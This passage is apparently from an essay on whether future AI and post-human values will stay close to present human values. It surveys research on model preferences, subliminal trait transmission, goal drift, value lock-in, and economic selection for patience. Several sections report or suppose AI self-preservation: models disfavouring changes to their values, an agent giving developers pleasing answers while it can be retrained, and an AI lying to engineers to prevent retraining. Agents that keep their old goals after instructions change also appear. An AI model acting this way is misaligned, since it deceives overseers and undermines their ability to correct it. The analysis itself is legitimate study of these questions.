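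But a model's preferences can be consistent without resembling anyone else's. A model that always ranked paper clips above people would do very well on this test. More relevantly, larger models' rankings also resembled each other more, which Mazeika and colleagues suggest comes from training on overlapping text. Wang and colleagues found similar agreement. The typical correlation between two models' preferences was about 0.79 for types of question, but only 0.5 to 0.6 for types of paid work.

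If shared text explains the agreement, it corresponds to m, the community average in the model of family likeness, and the developer corresponds to the parent. A developer with unusual values, like a parent with unusual values, would then produce a successor closer to the common average. This would be fairly good news for someone whose values are widespread, since it would matter less who built the successors. But neither group of researchers varied the text to test this explanation. Companies also use similar fine-tuning methods, and some training data comes from other models, either of which could explain the agreement.

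Some human patterns do appear in the models' choices. Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay of between one month and five years. Its choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which a reward loses value quickly at first as the delay grows, then more slowly. People tend to discount the future this way too. Someone who does might choose $1,000 today over $1,100 in a month, but $1,100 in thirteen months over $1,000 in twelve, and then regret the second choice as the date approaches. So even a model that closely resembled people would have habits that many of them would rather not pass on.

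Other results look much less human. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Few people would probably endorse either preference. A developer might not discover such preferences by asking the model directly, because it may deny them.

The comparison with real people is also weaker than it appears. Mazeika and colleagues found that most models had similar political values and leaned left, but they compared the models with US politicians simulated by another language model. That model could have misjudged the politicians just as it misjudges other things.

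Mistakes of this kind would matter more if models came to protect them. In the same tests, larger models tended to give lower rankings to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. The researchers stress that this doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values. But if later systems did resist, they would protect whatever values training had given them, including any that nobody intended.

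### Likeness to earlier models

Training on WildChat provides an everyday example of one model becoming more like another. The WildChat conversations were with GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides, and 72% of the relevant examples that Bhatia and colleagues sampled were neutral. Models trained on these conversations became more neutral too. They seem to have learned the older model's reticence from answers that openly showed it.

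Traits can also pass between models through data that shows no sign of them, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. In their experiments, a "teacher" model told to love cats wrote only sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that this effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing power by training a small add-on and leaving the original model unchanged. One model, Qwen, mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After it trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, the figure rose to as much as 50.4%, but only when the test began with the same standard instructions as the training. Without those instructions, it never exceeded 13.1%.

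The size of the add-on also mattered. A preference for cats passed best with a small add-on and a preference for eagles with a larger one, while a preference for dolphins never passed. When Nief and colleagues retrained the whole model instead of an add-on, the effect disappeared. They couldn't examine the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues had reliably found the effect, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

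The effect may also depend on whether teacher and student started as the same model. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a test of this with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The teacher learned the digits and also had three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The student saw only random noise and learned to match those three outputs. It got no training on its digit outputs, but it started with the same random settings as the teacher.

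The experiment was designed to distinguish between two explanations for any skill the student showed at reading digits. The extra outputs might have contained information about the digits, or the shared starting point might have given both networks a common internal layout, so that copying one part of the teacher also copied other parts. The paper's title suggests the second explanation. If it also holds for language models, hidden traits should pass most easily between closely related models, such as successive versions of one company's model.

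The teacher and student models may not need to be closely related, however. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) covers experiments in which one model writes the numbers and a different model trains on them. As the title indicates, more data can make the teacher's traits easier to recover. According to the paper, numbers from a teacher with no special trait can also shift a student's behaviour, so a shift alone doesn't prove that a trait has passed.

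For now, hidden transmission seems unlikely to preserve values through a long line of models. It is more of a concern for a developer who inspects the training data, finds only numbers and assumes they can't transmit values.

Agents can take up an earlier model's behaviour without any training. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike and colleagues, 2025) examines goal drift, the tendency of an agent to depart over time from the goal in its instructions. All the agents tested drifted more in long tasks where they had to adapt and were pushed towards another goal. One cause seems to be that agents increasingly imitate patterns in the record of what has already happened.

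*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. Each agent ran a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders pressed it to cut emissions instead. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept almost perfectly to its goal. The researchers then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Several continued the drift, and across all the trading tests only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drifting.

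Another test by Menon and colleagues is relevant to Tomasik's point about editing. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, they changed the goal in its instructions to reducing emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to. Although a goal on a computer is easy to rewrite, an agent's past behaviour can outweigh the change.

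Those goals were assignments for a single task, so the results are only weak evidence about values. A person who gives up on a project because colleagues keep complaining may still want the same things in life.

### What a forced choice can reveal

Much of the evidence about models' values comes from making them pick one of two options. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that the results depend heavily on requiring models to pick. They used 16 values that other researchers had drawn from documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI describe how their models should behave. They asked 24 models to compare the values in the abstract, and then to choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas where the values conflicted.

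When models had to pick a side every time, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely. It rose when models could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions, because this removed weak preferences. For one large Llama model, it rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when models could also give those answers in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and the correlation often fell to zero or below. A forced choice can therefore produce a clear ranking from a model that has no settled preference.

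This weakens the evidence from *Utility Engineering*, where models could answer only "A" or "B". It also affects the evidence from Wang and colleagues, although their models at least had to do the work they chose. In their study, more capable models chose more consistently between questions, with fewer cycles, but for paid work this trend largely disappeared after the researchers removed models that strongly favoured either the first or the second option.

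Even a settled preference in a present model is weak evidence about later agents that control resources. The stakes in these tests were things like sorting 20 words or 40, or managing money in a simulation, and no model had real resources to keep. An agent that cares about human welfare and one that only wants to avoid retraining both have reason to give the answers developers like, as long as developers can retrain them, so a test could easily score them the same. They would start to behave differently from each other once they had enough power to ignore developers, and none of these experiments put a model in that position.

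## Can values be kept fixed over very long times?

An agent that cares about the future has a reason to keep its present values, because its later self will act on whatever values it has by then. In a 2008 passage that Tomasik quotes, Stephen Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books. If an arsonist altered it to enjoy burning them, it would stop collecting books and start destroying them. This would be terrible by its present values, so Omohundro expects such agents to go to great lengths to protect their values.

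In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) calls an agent's aim of keeping its values fixed "goal-content integrity". He considers it a convergent instrumental goal, meaning one that helps achieve almost any final goal. It applies only to values, since a sensible agent changes its plans whenever it learns something useful. For software, Bostrom thinks this aim is more basic than survival. Deleting a program that protects wetlands does little harm to its goal if an exact copy carries on, whereas changing its values so that it drains wetlands would defeat that goal even though the program survives.

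If most agents act on this motive, step 2 of the majority-similarity argument becomes more plausible, because each generation will work to preserve the similarity.

Bostrom also describes cases where an agent would change its own values on purpose. It might make itself value promise-keeping for its own sake, and let others verify the change, so that they would offer it better deals. It might want to become more compassionate. It might also delete a value that it almost never needs, if storing it takes too many resources. For example, an agent with detailed views about how to treat whales might delete those views after moving to a galaxy without whales. The agent approves of these changes, so they aren't value drift, but deleting the views is still a loss for anyone who hoped the agent would go on caring about whales.

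### How strong the motive is

Something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that defenders of convergent goals often assume too quickly that an agent will pursue what is useful to it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

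Thorstad argues against the claim that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity, but his point also applies to preserving values. Suppose an honest AI system learns that its engineers plan to make it less honest, and that it could stop them by lying. Its honesty gives it a reason to lie, because lying would keep it honest in the future, but also a reason not to, because lying is dishonest. Which reason is stronger depends on the details of its values, so the general argument doesn't establish whether it would lie.

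The argument also works best for an agent with one clear goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* criticises convergence scenarios for assuming such an agent. An agent with a hundred loosely ordered concerns could let one fade, because the other ninety-nine would give it little reason to object.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* makes a more radical objection, that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals at all. An agent that gives up the goal of protecting wetlands will protect them less well, but it isn't neglecting any of its goals, because protecting wetlands is no longer one of them.

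This may be right about what rationality requires, but it is a weaker guide to what agents will do. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) restates the usual prediction that a rational AI will by default want to prevent tampering with its final goals. An agent that chooses actions by their expected effect on wetlands fits this prediction. It will refuse to stop caring about them, because it still cares when it makes that choice.

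Over very long periods, even a weak or uncommon motive to lock in values might be enough to make it happen. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. If that chance is 0.1% a year, the probability is 63% within 1,000 years and 99.995% within 10,000.

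Tomasik compares value drift to a golf ball that moves at random until it drops into a hole. He adds that the ball may never find a hole, or that something may knock it out again. So the argument depends on whether anyone can keep values fixed.

### Copying values without errors

Suppose an AI system redesigns itself many times, and each redesign has the same independent chance, e, of corrupting its values. The chance that the values survive n redesigns is:

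(1 − e)ⁿ

If e, the chance that a single redesign fails to preserve the values, is one in a billion, the values have about a 37% chance of surviving a billion redesigns and about a 0.005% chance of surviving ten billion. For a 99% chance of surviving a billion, e would have to be about one in 100 billion. A billion redesigns would take a billion years at one a year, but only about 32 years at one a second.

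In a remark that Tomasik quotes, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky also considers a billion changes. He argues that an AI that doesn't prove its changes correct is guaranteed to go wrong over that many, because each one carries a separate risk. In practice this is true unless the risk is tiny. If the risk is one in a million per change, the chance of making a billion changes without going wrong is practically zero. But Tomasik doubts that AI systems will be able to prove their changes correct, because today's most promising systems are hard to interpret and a less intelligent system would have to verify a more intelligent successor.

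The 37% can also describe a population. If many separate lineages each go through a billion redesigns, about 37% of them will keep the original values. If the rest have scattered among thousands of other sets of values, the original set will still be the most common, but no longer the majority. If most errors change values in the same direction, a different set could hold the majority instead.

Engineers can do much better by keeping several copies and comparing them. Suppose each of three copies has an independent 0.001 chance of corruption at every step, and the system then restores all three to the majority version. The values are lost only if at least two copies fail in the same step, and the probability of that is about 0.000003. That is still far too high for a billion steps, but adding a few more copies lowers it enormously.

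| Copies | Chance of losing the values at each step | Chance of surviving a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 0.000003 | practically 0 |
| 5 | 0.00000001 | 0.005% |
| 7 | 0.000000000035 | 97% |
| 9 | 0.00000000000013 | 99.99% |

Forethought relies on this effect and notes that engineers already have more efficient ways to correct errors than simple voting. The approach works for calculations as well as storage, and the extra hardware it needs grows slowly as the calculation gets longer.

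This assumes the copies fail independently. Suppose a tenth of the errors come from a design flaw that affects every copy at once. Voting among three copies then reduces the error rate from 0.001 to about 0.0001, and adding more copies hardly helps, because they all have the flaw. Forethought gives the example of a meteor that hits a computer and destroys every copy inside it. Keeping copies in different places solves that problem, but it doesn't help if the same mistaken update reaches all of them.

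### Applying old values to new situations

Error correction protects stored information, but a changed mind may interpret it differently. Suppose a civilisation preserves the instruction to count every person's welfare equally. Thousands of years later, its AI systems encounter a digital mind with a thousand identical copies. They could count it as one person or as a thousand, and build very different worlds as a result. Comparing the stored instructions won't help, because they are all identical. Similarly, Bostrom notes that an agent that changes its basic picture of what the world contains may have to translate its goals into new terms.

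Forethought's solution is to store whole minds as well as instructions. The writers of the Bible left too little detail for people to work out what they would have thought about a new technology. A preserved AI system that understood the values of an institution's founders could judge new cases. The institution could start a fresh copy whenever it faced a hard decision, so that the copy would have had no chance to drift. It could also brief several copies differently and let them discuss the question.

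But a fresh copy must learn about a new situation before judging it, and this learning might change its values. Briefing the copies differently helps if their values change in different directions. If learning certain facts changes the values of every mind of that design in the same way, the copies will agree with each other but not with their founders. The copies may be right, in which case overruling them would prevent moral progress.

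A cautious institution could keep disturbing arguments away from its AI systems, or even halt progress in philosophy and technology. Forethought calls these options extreme. They would preserve some values by giving up others, such as the wish to find out what is right. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to, but they admit they can't rule out every possible source of drift.

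### Events from outside

Even perfectly copied values can be lost if a war destroys every copy or a conqueror replaces them. Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* models such events to estimate how long the effects of present actions might last. He considers someone who tries to put the world into a better state, for example by preventing human extinction or improving moral values. An "exogenous nullifying event" is anything that later cancels the difference this person made. It might destroy the better state, or it might bring that state about even if the person had failed.

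If such events happen at a constant rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt), where e here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

| r per year | Years until the chance falls to half | Chance after 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 | practically 0 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 0.005% |
| 0.000135 | 5,100 | 26% |
| 0.000001 | 693,000 | 99% |

Tarsney compares spending $1 million on preventing human extinction with spending it on public health in poor countries. Using cautious figures, and assuming that people eventually settle other stars, he finds that preventing extinction does more expected good only if r is below about 0.000135. If people never leave Earth, r has to be below about 0.000000012.

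He doesn't estimate r for values. It is probably higher than the rate for survival, because a civilisation can survive a revolution that replaces its values. But the formula gives the chance that a person's effort still makes a difference, which can differ from the chance that their values survive. If everyone would eventually have adopted those values anyway, the effort stops making a difference even though the values spread to everyone.

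The rate may also not be constant. Tarsney defends a constant rate as a cautious assumption, partly because people a century ago couldn't have imagined most of today's worst risks, so new risks may replace the ones humanity overcomes. He also starts counting 1,000 years from now, when an unusually dangerous period might be over. If a civilisation could keep reducing r, its values might last far longer than the times in the table.

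### When shares of influence stop changing

Even if every agent keeps its values, some values may gain influence while others lose it. Christiano's 2014 post describes a simple model in which these shifts eventually stop. In the model, resources produce more resources, and whoever controls the existing resources also controls the new ones. If everyone reinvests everything, a set of values with 1% of the world's resources today will still have 1% in a million years. If some people spend their resources instead, their share shrinks until patient investors own nearly everything, and then the shares stop changing.

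Christiano calls the model naive and says it clearly doesn't describe the present. He thinks the distribution of wealth 1,000 years ago had little predictable effect on the world today. He gives four reasons the model fails, and expects machine intelligence to weaken or reverse each one.

| Why shares change today | How machine intelligence could change this |
|---|---|
| People have little control over the next generation's values | Owners or earlier machines choose the values of new machines |
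| Most income goes to workers | Machines do the work, so their owners get the income |
| Governments tax or confiscate large fortunes | Machines gain political rights, so redistribution has no particular reason to reduce their values' share |
| Owners die, and their managers have other values | A machine with the owner's exact values manages the resources indefinitely |

The effect of wages is the easiest to quantify. Christiano estimates that someone who owns 1% of the world's capital receives only about 0.3% of the world's output. Suppose everyone saves the same fraction of their income and the world's capital doubles each generation. After one generation, this person owns 1% of the old capital but only 0.3% of the new, or 0.65% of the total. After three generations, they own 0.27%. If machines did all the work, the owner would receive 1% of all income and keep a 1% share.

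Christiano argues that random losses don't change the result. If accidents destroy 1% of everything each year, everyone's holdings grow more slowly. If the losses benefit lucky strangers, an investor with 1% of all resources can also own 1% of those strangers, since they would be machines too. He concludes that it is plausible, but far from certain, that machine intelligence would fix the distribution of influence for a very long time.

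This would be good news for the majority-similarity argument if our values controlled most resources when the shares stopped changing.

Tomasik replies that investors don't all have the same luck, since some put their money into Google and others into Pets.com. When a commenter made a similar point, Christiano agreed that his argument shows only that shares are constant in expectation, and that actual shares could vary considerably.

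This concession should matter a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether the future will probably be good. Suppose our values control 60% of resources, and each century a fair gamble moves that share up or down by 10 percentage points until it reaches 0% or 100%. The expected share is always 60%, so someone who cares equally about each extra galaxy has no reason to mind. But the share takes 24 centuries on average to reach an endpoint, and it has a 40% chance of ending at 0%.

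Investors could reduce the role of luck by each buying a small share of everything. Tomasik answers that some investments, such as stakes in very young companies, are hard to buy this way. Unless everyone diversifies, those who happen to pick the most successful investments will still end up richer than the rest.

Tomasik also doubts that the system of ownership will last. Almost every political institution that once seemed robust, from the Egyptian dynasties to the Soviet Union, eventually fell. Christiano argued in the comments that wiping out half of all capitalists at random wouldn't change anyone's expected share. But Tomasik points out that losses in war aren't random. People with similar values tend to live near each other, and Germany's losses in the Second World War resulted partly from its government's values.

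Coalitions can also shift influence in a predictable direction. If one power seems about to dominate, the others may unite against it or join it. Christiano accepts that if 10% of people held some value and everyone else tried to eliminate it, his model would fail, with or without machines. A group with 60% of resources is safer, because its rivals can't match it even if they unite. But a majority that shares our values may itself be a coalition, and two halves of it could agree about human welfare and still go to war over religion.

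If the values themselves mutate, as Tomasik fears, even their expected share falls. For example, if our values start with 80% of resources, have a 37% chance of surviving the copying process, and never gain new followers, their expected share falls to about 29%.

### Institutions that could last for millions of years

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* describes a more deliberate way to keep values fixed. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. The paper argues that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution run by AGI and gave it the means to defend itself, the institution could pursue its founders' aims for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

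Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman support this by looking at why governments have fallen in the past:

- **Foreign powers:** Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before other countries defeated it. A dominant institution would have no foreign rivals.
- **Death:** New leaders often have new ideas, but AI systems don't age.
- **New technology:** Farming probably made people more willing to accept hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism spread. This kind of disruption would end once people had invented every important technology.
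- **Rebellion:** Soldiers and officials can desert a government, but AI systems that share its goals would have no reason to.

The main remaining threats would be alien civilisations, resources eventually running out and unknown physical events. Forethought is most confident about stability over millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could achieve that by stagnating. These are claims about what is feasible, and they depend on someone first learning how to give AI systems the intended values.

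Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that events this century are fairly likely to have effects that last this long. Its author expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century. He expects most of that fall to come from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover.

An AGI enforcing a constitution could keep values fixed by reloading its own original version to check whether later versions had drifted. Immortality could also keep values fixed. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. People might also edit their own minds, and a religious zealot could remove the ability to doubt.

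Space settlement could have the same effect without anyone intending it. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles one first can keep it indefinitely. Shares of influence would then stay roughly constant, as in Christiano's model. But hostile coalitions would be much less of a threat, because even a large one couldn't take a well-defended star.

The essay also suggests that leaders could gain permanent control in stages. A government that can secure its power for 10 years might use that time to secure it for another 20, then another 40, and so on. The essay calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

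Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk falls. If the government has a 10% chance of losing power in each period, regardless of the period's length, it has a 17% chance of lasting through 17 periods, or about 1.3 million years. It will almost certainly fall eventually. But if the risk halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, its chance of lasting forever is about 81%. In Tarsney's terms, r would fall so quickly that the event that ends the values might never happen.

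### Why stability might fail

Error correction can only protect something definite, and a society's values may not exist in any one place. Tomasik thinks advanced AI could take the form of a society of many agents, with no overall goal written down. Even if each agent kept its own values perfectly, their joint decisions could change as they traded, formed alliances and gained or lost power. A world government might be able to give all its members identical values, and Tomasik thinks this would be easier with digital minds than it was with people in past totalitarian states.

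Hanson has similar doubts. In remarks that Tomasik quotes, Hanson accepts that engineers might build competitive AIs whose values are small, separate components, stored in many copies and shielded from changes elsewhere in the system. He expects these AIs to drift much less than people do, but competition and shifts in influence would still change the overall mix of values. Stopping this would take global coordination, which he thinks humanity isn't close to achieving.

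Protecting values might also take too many resources. In the comments on *Why might the future be good?*, a reader asked whether agents with stable values could survive competition with other agents. Christiano replied that a competitor unable to reason about the future seems weak in the long run, and could win only by doing something irreversible, such as killing everyone else. The reader then explained that they were worried about efficiency, because the stable agents that people can build in time may need too many resources to run and might survive only if they had no rivals.

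Christiano's reply doesn't address this version of the objection, because a rival can reason very well about the future and still take more risks with its own values. Suppose testing every redesign makes careful agents grow 1% a year more slowly than careless ones. As in the earlier example, careful agents who began with an 80% majority would lose it in about 140 years. By then the careless agents would own half of everything and still be gaining, though many of them may have values their founders would have hated.

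Forethought's answer to competition is that a dominant coalition could be so far ahead that no rival's advantage would matter. That may be true, but it applies only once a coalition is dominant. Before then, a coalition might lose the race because it spends time protecting its values.

### Whose values would last

If values can be kept stable, steps 2 and 3 of the majority-similarity argument would hold, step 2 because values would no longer change and step 3 because competition would no longer matter. But error correction preserves cruel values as accurately as kind ones, so the outcome would depend on the values of those in power at the moment of lock-in.

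The values that get fixed might not be those of most people, since a small group could control the AI systems that run the army. *Persistent Path-Dependence* warns that people who become global dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. If governments auction off star systems, the richest people at the time could end up with most of them. If a dictator designs the citizens, even universal support for the regime would show only that they were designed to support it.

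Lock-in could be harmful even if it preserved the values most people hold, because it would preserve their mistakes too. If the strongest governments of 1800 had been able to fix their values permanently, slavery might still be legal. *Persistent Path-Dependence* mentions Max Planck's suggestion that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones have better views. If moral progress works the same way, people could end it by designing successors who agree with them.

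Forethought suggests that an institution could instead resist all changes except those from approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. It could also become stable gradually, over hundreds of years, as people grew more confident about what they wanted. This would leave room to correct mistakes. But whoever held power at the start would still decide who could vote and which kinds of reflection to allow.

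## Does selection favour those who care about the future?

Christiano expects competition to favour agents with plans for the distant future, even if careful agents can lose a race to careless ones. In *Why might the future be good?*, he rejects the common picture in which competition strips away empathy and leaves only self-interest. "What natural selection selects for is patience," he writes, and calls this one of the most solid features of an uncertain future.

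Christiano gives three examples in which people give up something now for influence later. Patient investors do better over time and accumulate much of the wealth. People who care more about the future may have more children in order to influence it, so more of the people in later generations will be their descendants. People who care what government looks like in 100 years will use their political influence to shape it, while others use theirs to win today. Christiano expects that, over 1,000 years, people's wishes about their own lives will lose nearly all their influence to wishes about what society will be like.

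History doesn't look like this, which he explains partly by saying that children are poor copies of their parents. He adds that animals rarely work backwards from a distant goal. They follow mostly short-sighted drives that happened to make their ancestors multiply. He sees something similar in organisations. A company that pursues growth for its own sake grows easily, while a charity that wants growth only as a means finds it hard to expand without compromising its purpose. If people build agents that can plan far ahead, a charitable agent could expand just as aggressively as a greedy one, and selection would no longer favour the greedy one's values.

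This reason for optimism differs from the majority-similarity argument and partly conflicts with it. Christiano thinks most people's preferences today concern the near term, and he expects those preferences to lose influence. If 80% of people share our values but care mainly about the present, selection for patience will reduce their influence. Step 3, the claim that competition doesn't favour foreign values, then holds only if the patient minority also shares our values.

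Some of his examples are more convincing than others. Political influence is hard to save up, because a party that gives up this year's election may have less influence next year, and the winners can repeal whatever it achieved. People may have large families more because of religion or custom than because of plans for the distant future, and their children may not keep their values. Wealth is the most convincing example, because it compounds and its owner can leave it alone for a long time.

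### How a small difference in thrift adds up

Suppose two groups both earn 5% a year on their wealth. After collecting the return, one group spends 1% of what it has and the other spends 3%. The thrifty group starts with 1% of all wealth.

| Years | Thrifty group's share of wealth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 7% |
| 225 | 50% |
| 300 | 82% |
| 450 | 99% |

Each year the thrifty group keeps 99% of its wealth and the other group keeps 97%, so the ratio of the thrifty group's wealth to the other's grows by about 2.1% a year (0.99/0.97). The 5% return cancels out, so the table would be the same with a return of 2% or 10%, as long as both groups earned it. Starting small isn't much of an obstacle, since a thrifty group with a millionth of all wealth would own half after about 677 years.

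After 225 years, the spenders have about 62 times as much wealth as they started with, but a smaller share of the total. This halves their influence over the future, which is a loss for anyone who wants to shape it. But someone who wants a comfortable life has little reason to mind, which may be why Christiano's process could run for a long time without much resistance.

But the example assumes that both groups keep the same habits for centuries. That is unlikely in human families, since a thrifty couple may have a child who spends everything. A trust with strict rules or a machine with stable values might keep the same habits for longer.

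### What economists have proved

The idea predates Christiano's post. In 1928 Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, conjectured that if some households are more patient than others, the patient ones will end up owning all the capital. The economist Robert Becker's *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980) confirmed this for the long-run state of a simple economy. Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved that, in Ramsey's original setting with a ban on borrowing, the most patient household owns all the capital after a finite time.

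The mechanism is a falling return on capital. Suppose patient households keep saving as long as capital earns more than 2%, while the others save only if it earns more than 4%. When capital is scarce, it earns, say, 8%, and everyone saves. As capital accumulates, the return falls below 4%, and the less patient households start to run down their wealth while the patient ones keep buying capital. By the time the return settles at 2%, the less patient households own nothing and live on their wages.

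Hayashi notes that if the interest rate stays constant instead of falling, the wealth of some households shrinks towards nothing, or to subsistence, while that of others grows without limit. The spenders in the example above escape this decline only because they never spend more than they earn.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The households live forever, or care about their heirs exactly as they care about themselves. Their patience never changes, and nobody taxes or robs them. In the simplest version, every household is also assumed to be too small to affect prices, which is odd when one household may own all the capital.

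A small change to the model can alter the result. Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, study an economy where new people keep arriving with no wealth and existing members don't plan for them. Depending on the circumstances, the most patient people own all the capital or less patient people keep some of it.

Patience also isn't enough if patient people invest badly. Blume and Easley's 2007 review, *Market Competition and Selection*, describes a result they published in 1992. Suppose one trader saves at least as large a fraction of their wealth as anyone else, and divides those savings among possible events in proportion to their true probabilities. If nobody else does both, this trader eventually owns all the wealth.

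A second example shows how the two conditions trade off. Suppose both groups invest all their savings in bets on a yearly coin toss, at odds set by the market. The coin is fair, but the thrifty group believes that heads has a 60% chance, so it puts 60% of its savings on heads and 40% on tails. The spenders put half on each. Over one head and one tail, the thrifty group multiplies its savings by 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 times the product of the two payouts, while the spenders multiply theirs by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 times the same product. The mistake therefore costs the thrifty group 4% every two years relative to the spenders, which almost exactly cancels the gain of about 4% from spending a third as much.

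Willingness to take risks can matter too. An investment that gains 60% or loses 50% with equal chances returns 5% on average, but one gain and one loss turn $100 into $80. A patient investor who put everything into it every year would almost certainly be ruined. In Blume and Easley's later work, however, attitudes to risk do not affect who survives if markets are complete, meaning people can insure against or bet on every possible event. Survival then depends on patience and the accuracy of people's beliefs.

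Real markets are incomplete, and in incomplete markets better-informed people can lose out. If optimists bid up the price of an asset, people with accurate beliefs may sensibly decide to save less and spend more now, which can eventually leave the optimists with all the wealth.

### Why automation might strengthen the effect

Patient people have had thousands of years to take over, yet they haven't. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) offers an explanation besides wars and wasteful heirs, which is that capital has needed workers. As the rich accumulated more machines, each extra machine earned less and workers became more valuable, so wages rose and limited the inequality that saving alone could produce.

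Trammell and Patel expect this correction to fail once AI and robots can do all the work, because extra machines will stay useful without extra workers. They expect nearly all income to go to owners of capital, and the world to eventually belong to those who start out richest, save the most, take about the right amount of risk, and are best able to bind themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. A family that spent its fortune could never recover, because it couldn't earn a new one by working.

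This supports Christiano's claim about patience but adds a condition he doesn't mention, a large fortune at the start. Trammell and Patel point out that big investors tend to earn higher returns, partly because they can buy into fast-growing private companies. If the spenders in the first example earned 7.2% while the thrifty group earned 5%, the thrifty group would stay at about 1% of all wealth indefinitely. So a small group of patient altruists might never catch up with rich people who care much less about the future.

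Selection rewards saving, whatever the motive. A billionaire who hoards money out of vanity increases their share of the world's wealth just as fast as one who saves to help people in the year 3000. The altruist may even do worse, because helping people eventually means spending the money.

### When fanatics care about the future too

Selection for patience could give patient people more influence without making them any kinder. Suppose patient people hold 1% of all wealth, with 60% of that share belonging to kind people and 40% to cruel people. If both groups save at the same rate, selection could raise their combined share from 1% to 99% and still leave the split at 60 to 40.

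Crawford builds his critique around this gap, which threatens the second of the three premises he finds in Christiano's argument, that the people who care most about the future have values only modestly worse than Christiano's own. Christiano wrote mostly about altruists and egoists, but Crawford writes about people with long-term and short-term concerns, because he finds it much less plausible that altruists as such will have outsized influence.

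Crawford then divides the long-term thinkers into the "aligned", who roughly share Christiano's values, and fanatics, such as Nazis or religious extremists. He models the competition between groups with the replicator equation, in which a group's share of the population grows when its propagation rate is above average and shrinks when it is below. A time step can be a year, a decade or a generation.

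With only two groups, the one with the higher rate always takes over in the end. Crawford starts the aligned group at 1% with a rate of 1.1, and gives everyone else a rate of 1. He says that the aligned reach 5% within 7 steps, but by his equation they have only 2% by then and need about 16 or 17 steps to reach 5%. His figures for a larger advantage do fit the equation. With a rate of 1.5, the aligned pass 10% within 5 steps and reach 60% within 10. The error doesn't affect his argument, but it changes the estimate of how long the process takes. If a step is a decade, an aligned group with a rate of 1.1 needs about 165 years to reach 5%, not 70.

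The result changes when he adds fanatics. The aligned still start at 1% with a rate of 1.5, the fanatics start at 0.2% with a rate of 1.8, and everyone else has a rate of 1. The equation gives these shares:

| Step | Aligned | Fanatics | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 8.4 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| 10 | 18% | 71% | 12% |
| 15 | 5% | 94% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 1% | 99% | practically 0% |

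The aligned share grows tenfold in the first five steps because the aligned group's rate, 1.5, is well above the average, which starts at about 1.007. But the fanatics keep pushing the average up, and when it passes 1.5, around step 8.4, the aligned share starts to fall. By step 20 it is back near 1%. Selection has favoured people who care about the future throughout, as Christiano predicted, but people who share his values are about as common as they were at the start.

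Crawford admits that no fanatical group is likely to spread faster than the aligned forever, but he finds it equally implausible that the aligned would always spread faster than every fanatical group. In an appendix, he gives a case that favours Christiano. The aligned start at 5% of the population and grow at a steady rate of 1.5, while ten fanatical groups start at 9.5% each. The fanatical groups take turns growing at a rate of 2 for one step, and the other nine grow at 0.8. One of them is always growing faster than the aligned, but each averages only 0.92. After ten steps, when each has had one turn at the high rate, the aligned make up about 95% of the population.

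So a movement that spreads explosively and then collapses is less of a threat than one that grows slightly faster than its rivals for centuries. Nobody knows these long-run growth rates. Crawford thinks we lack even a principled way to assign probabilities to them, and concludes that we should be deeply uncertain about whether the future will be good.

### Whether moderate values have an advantage

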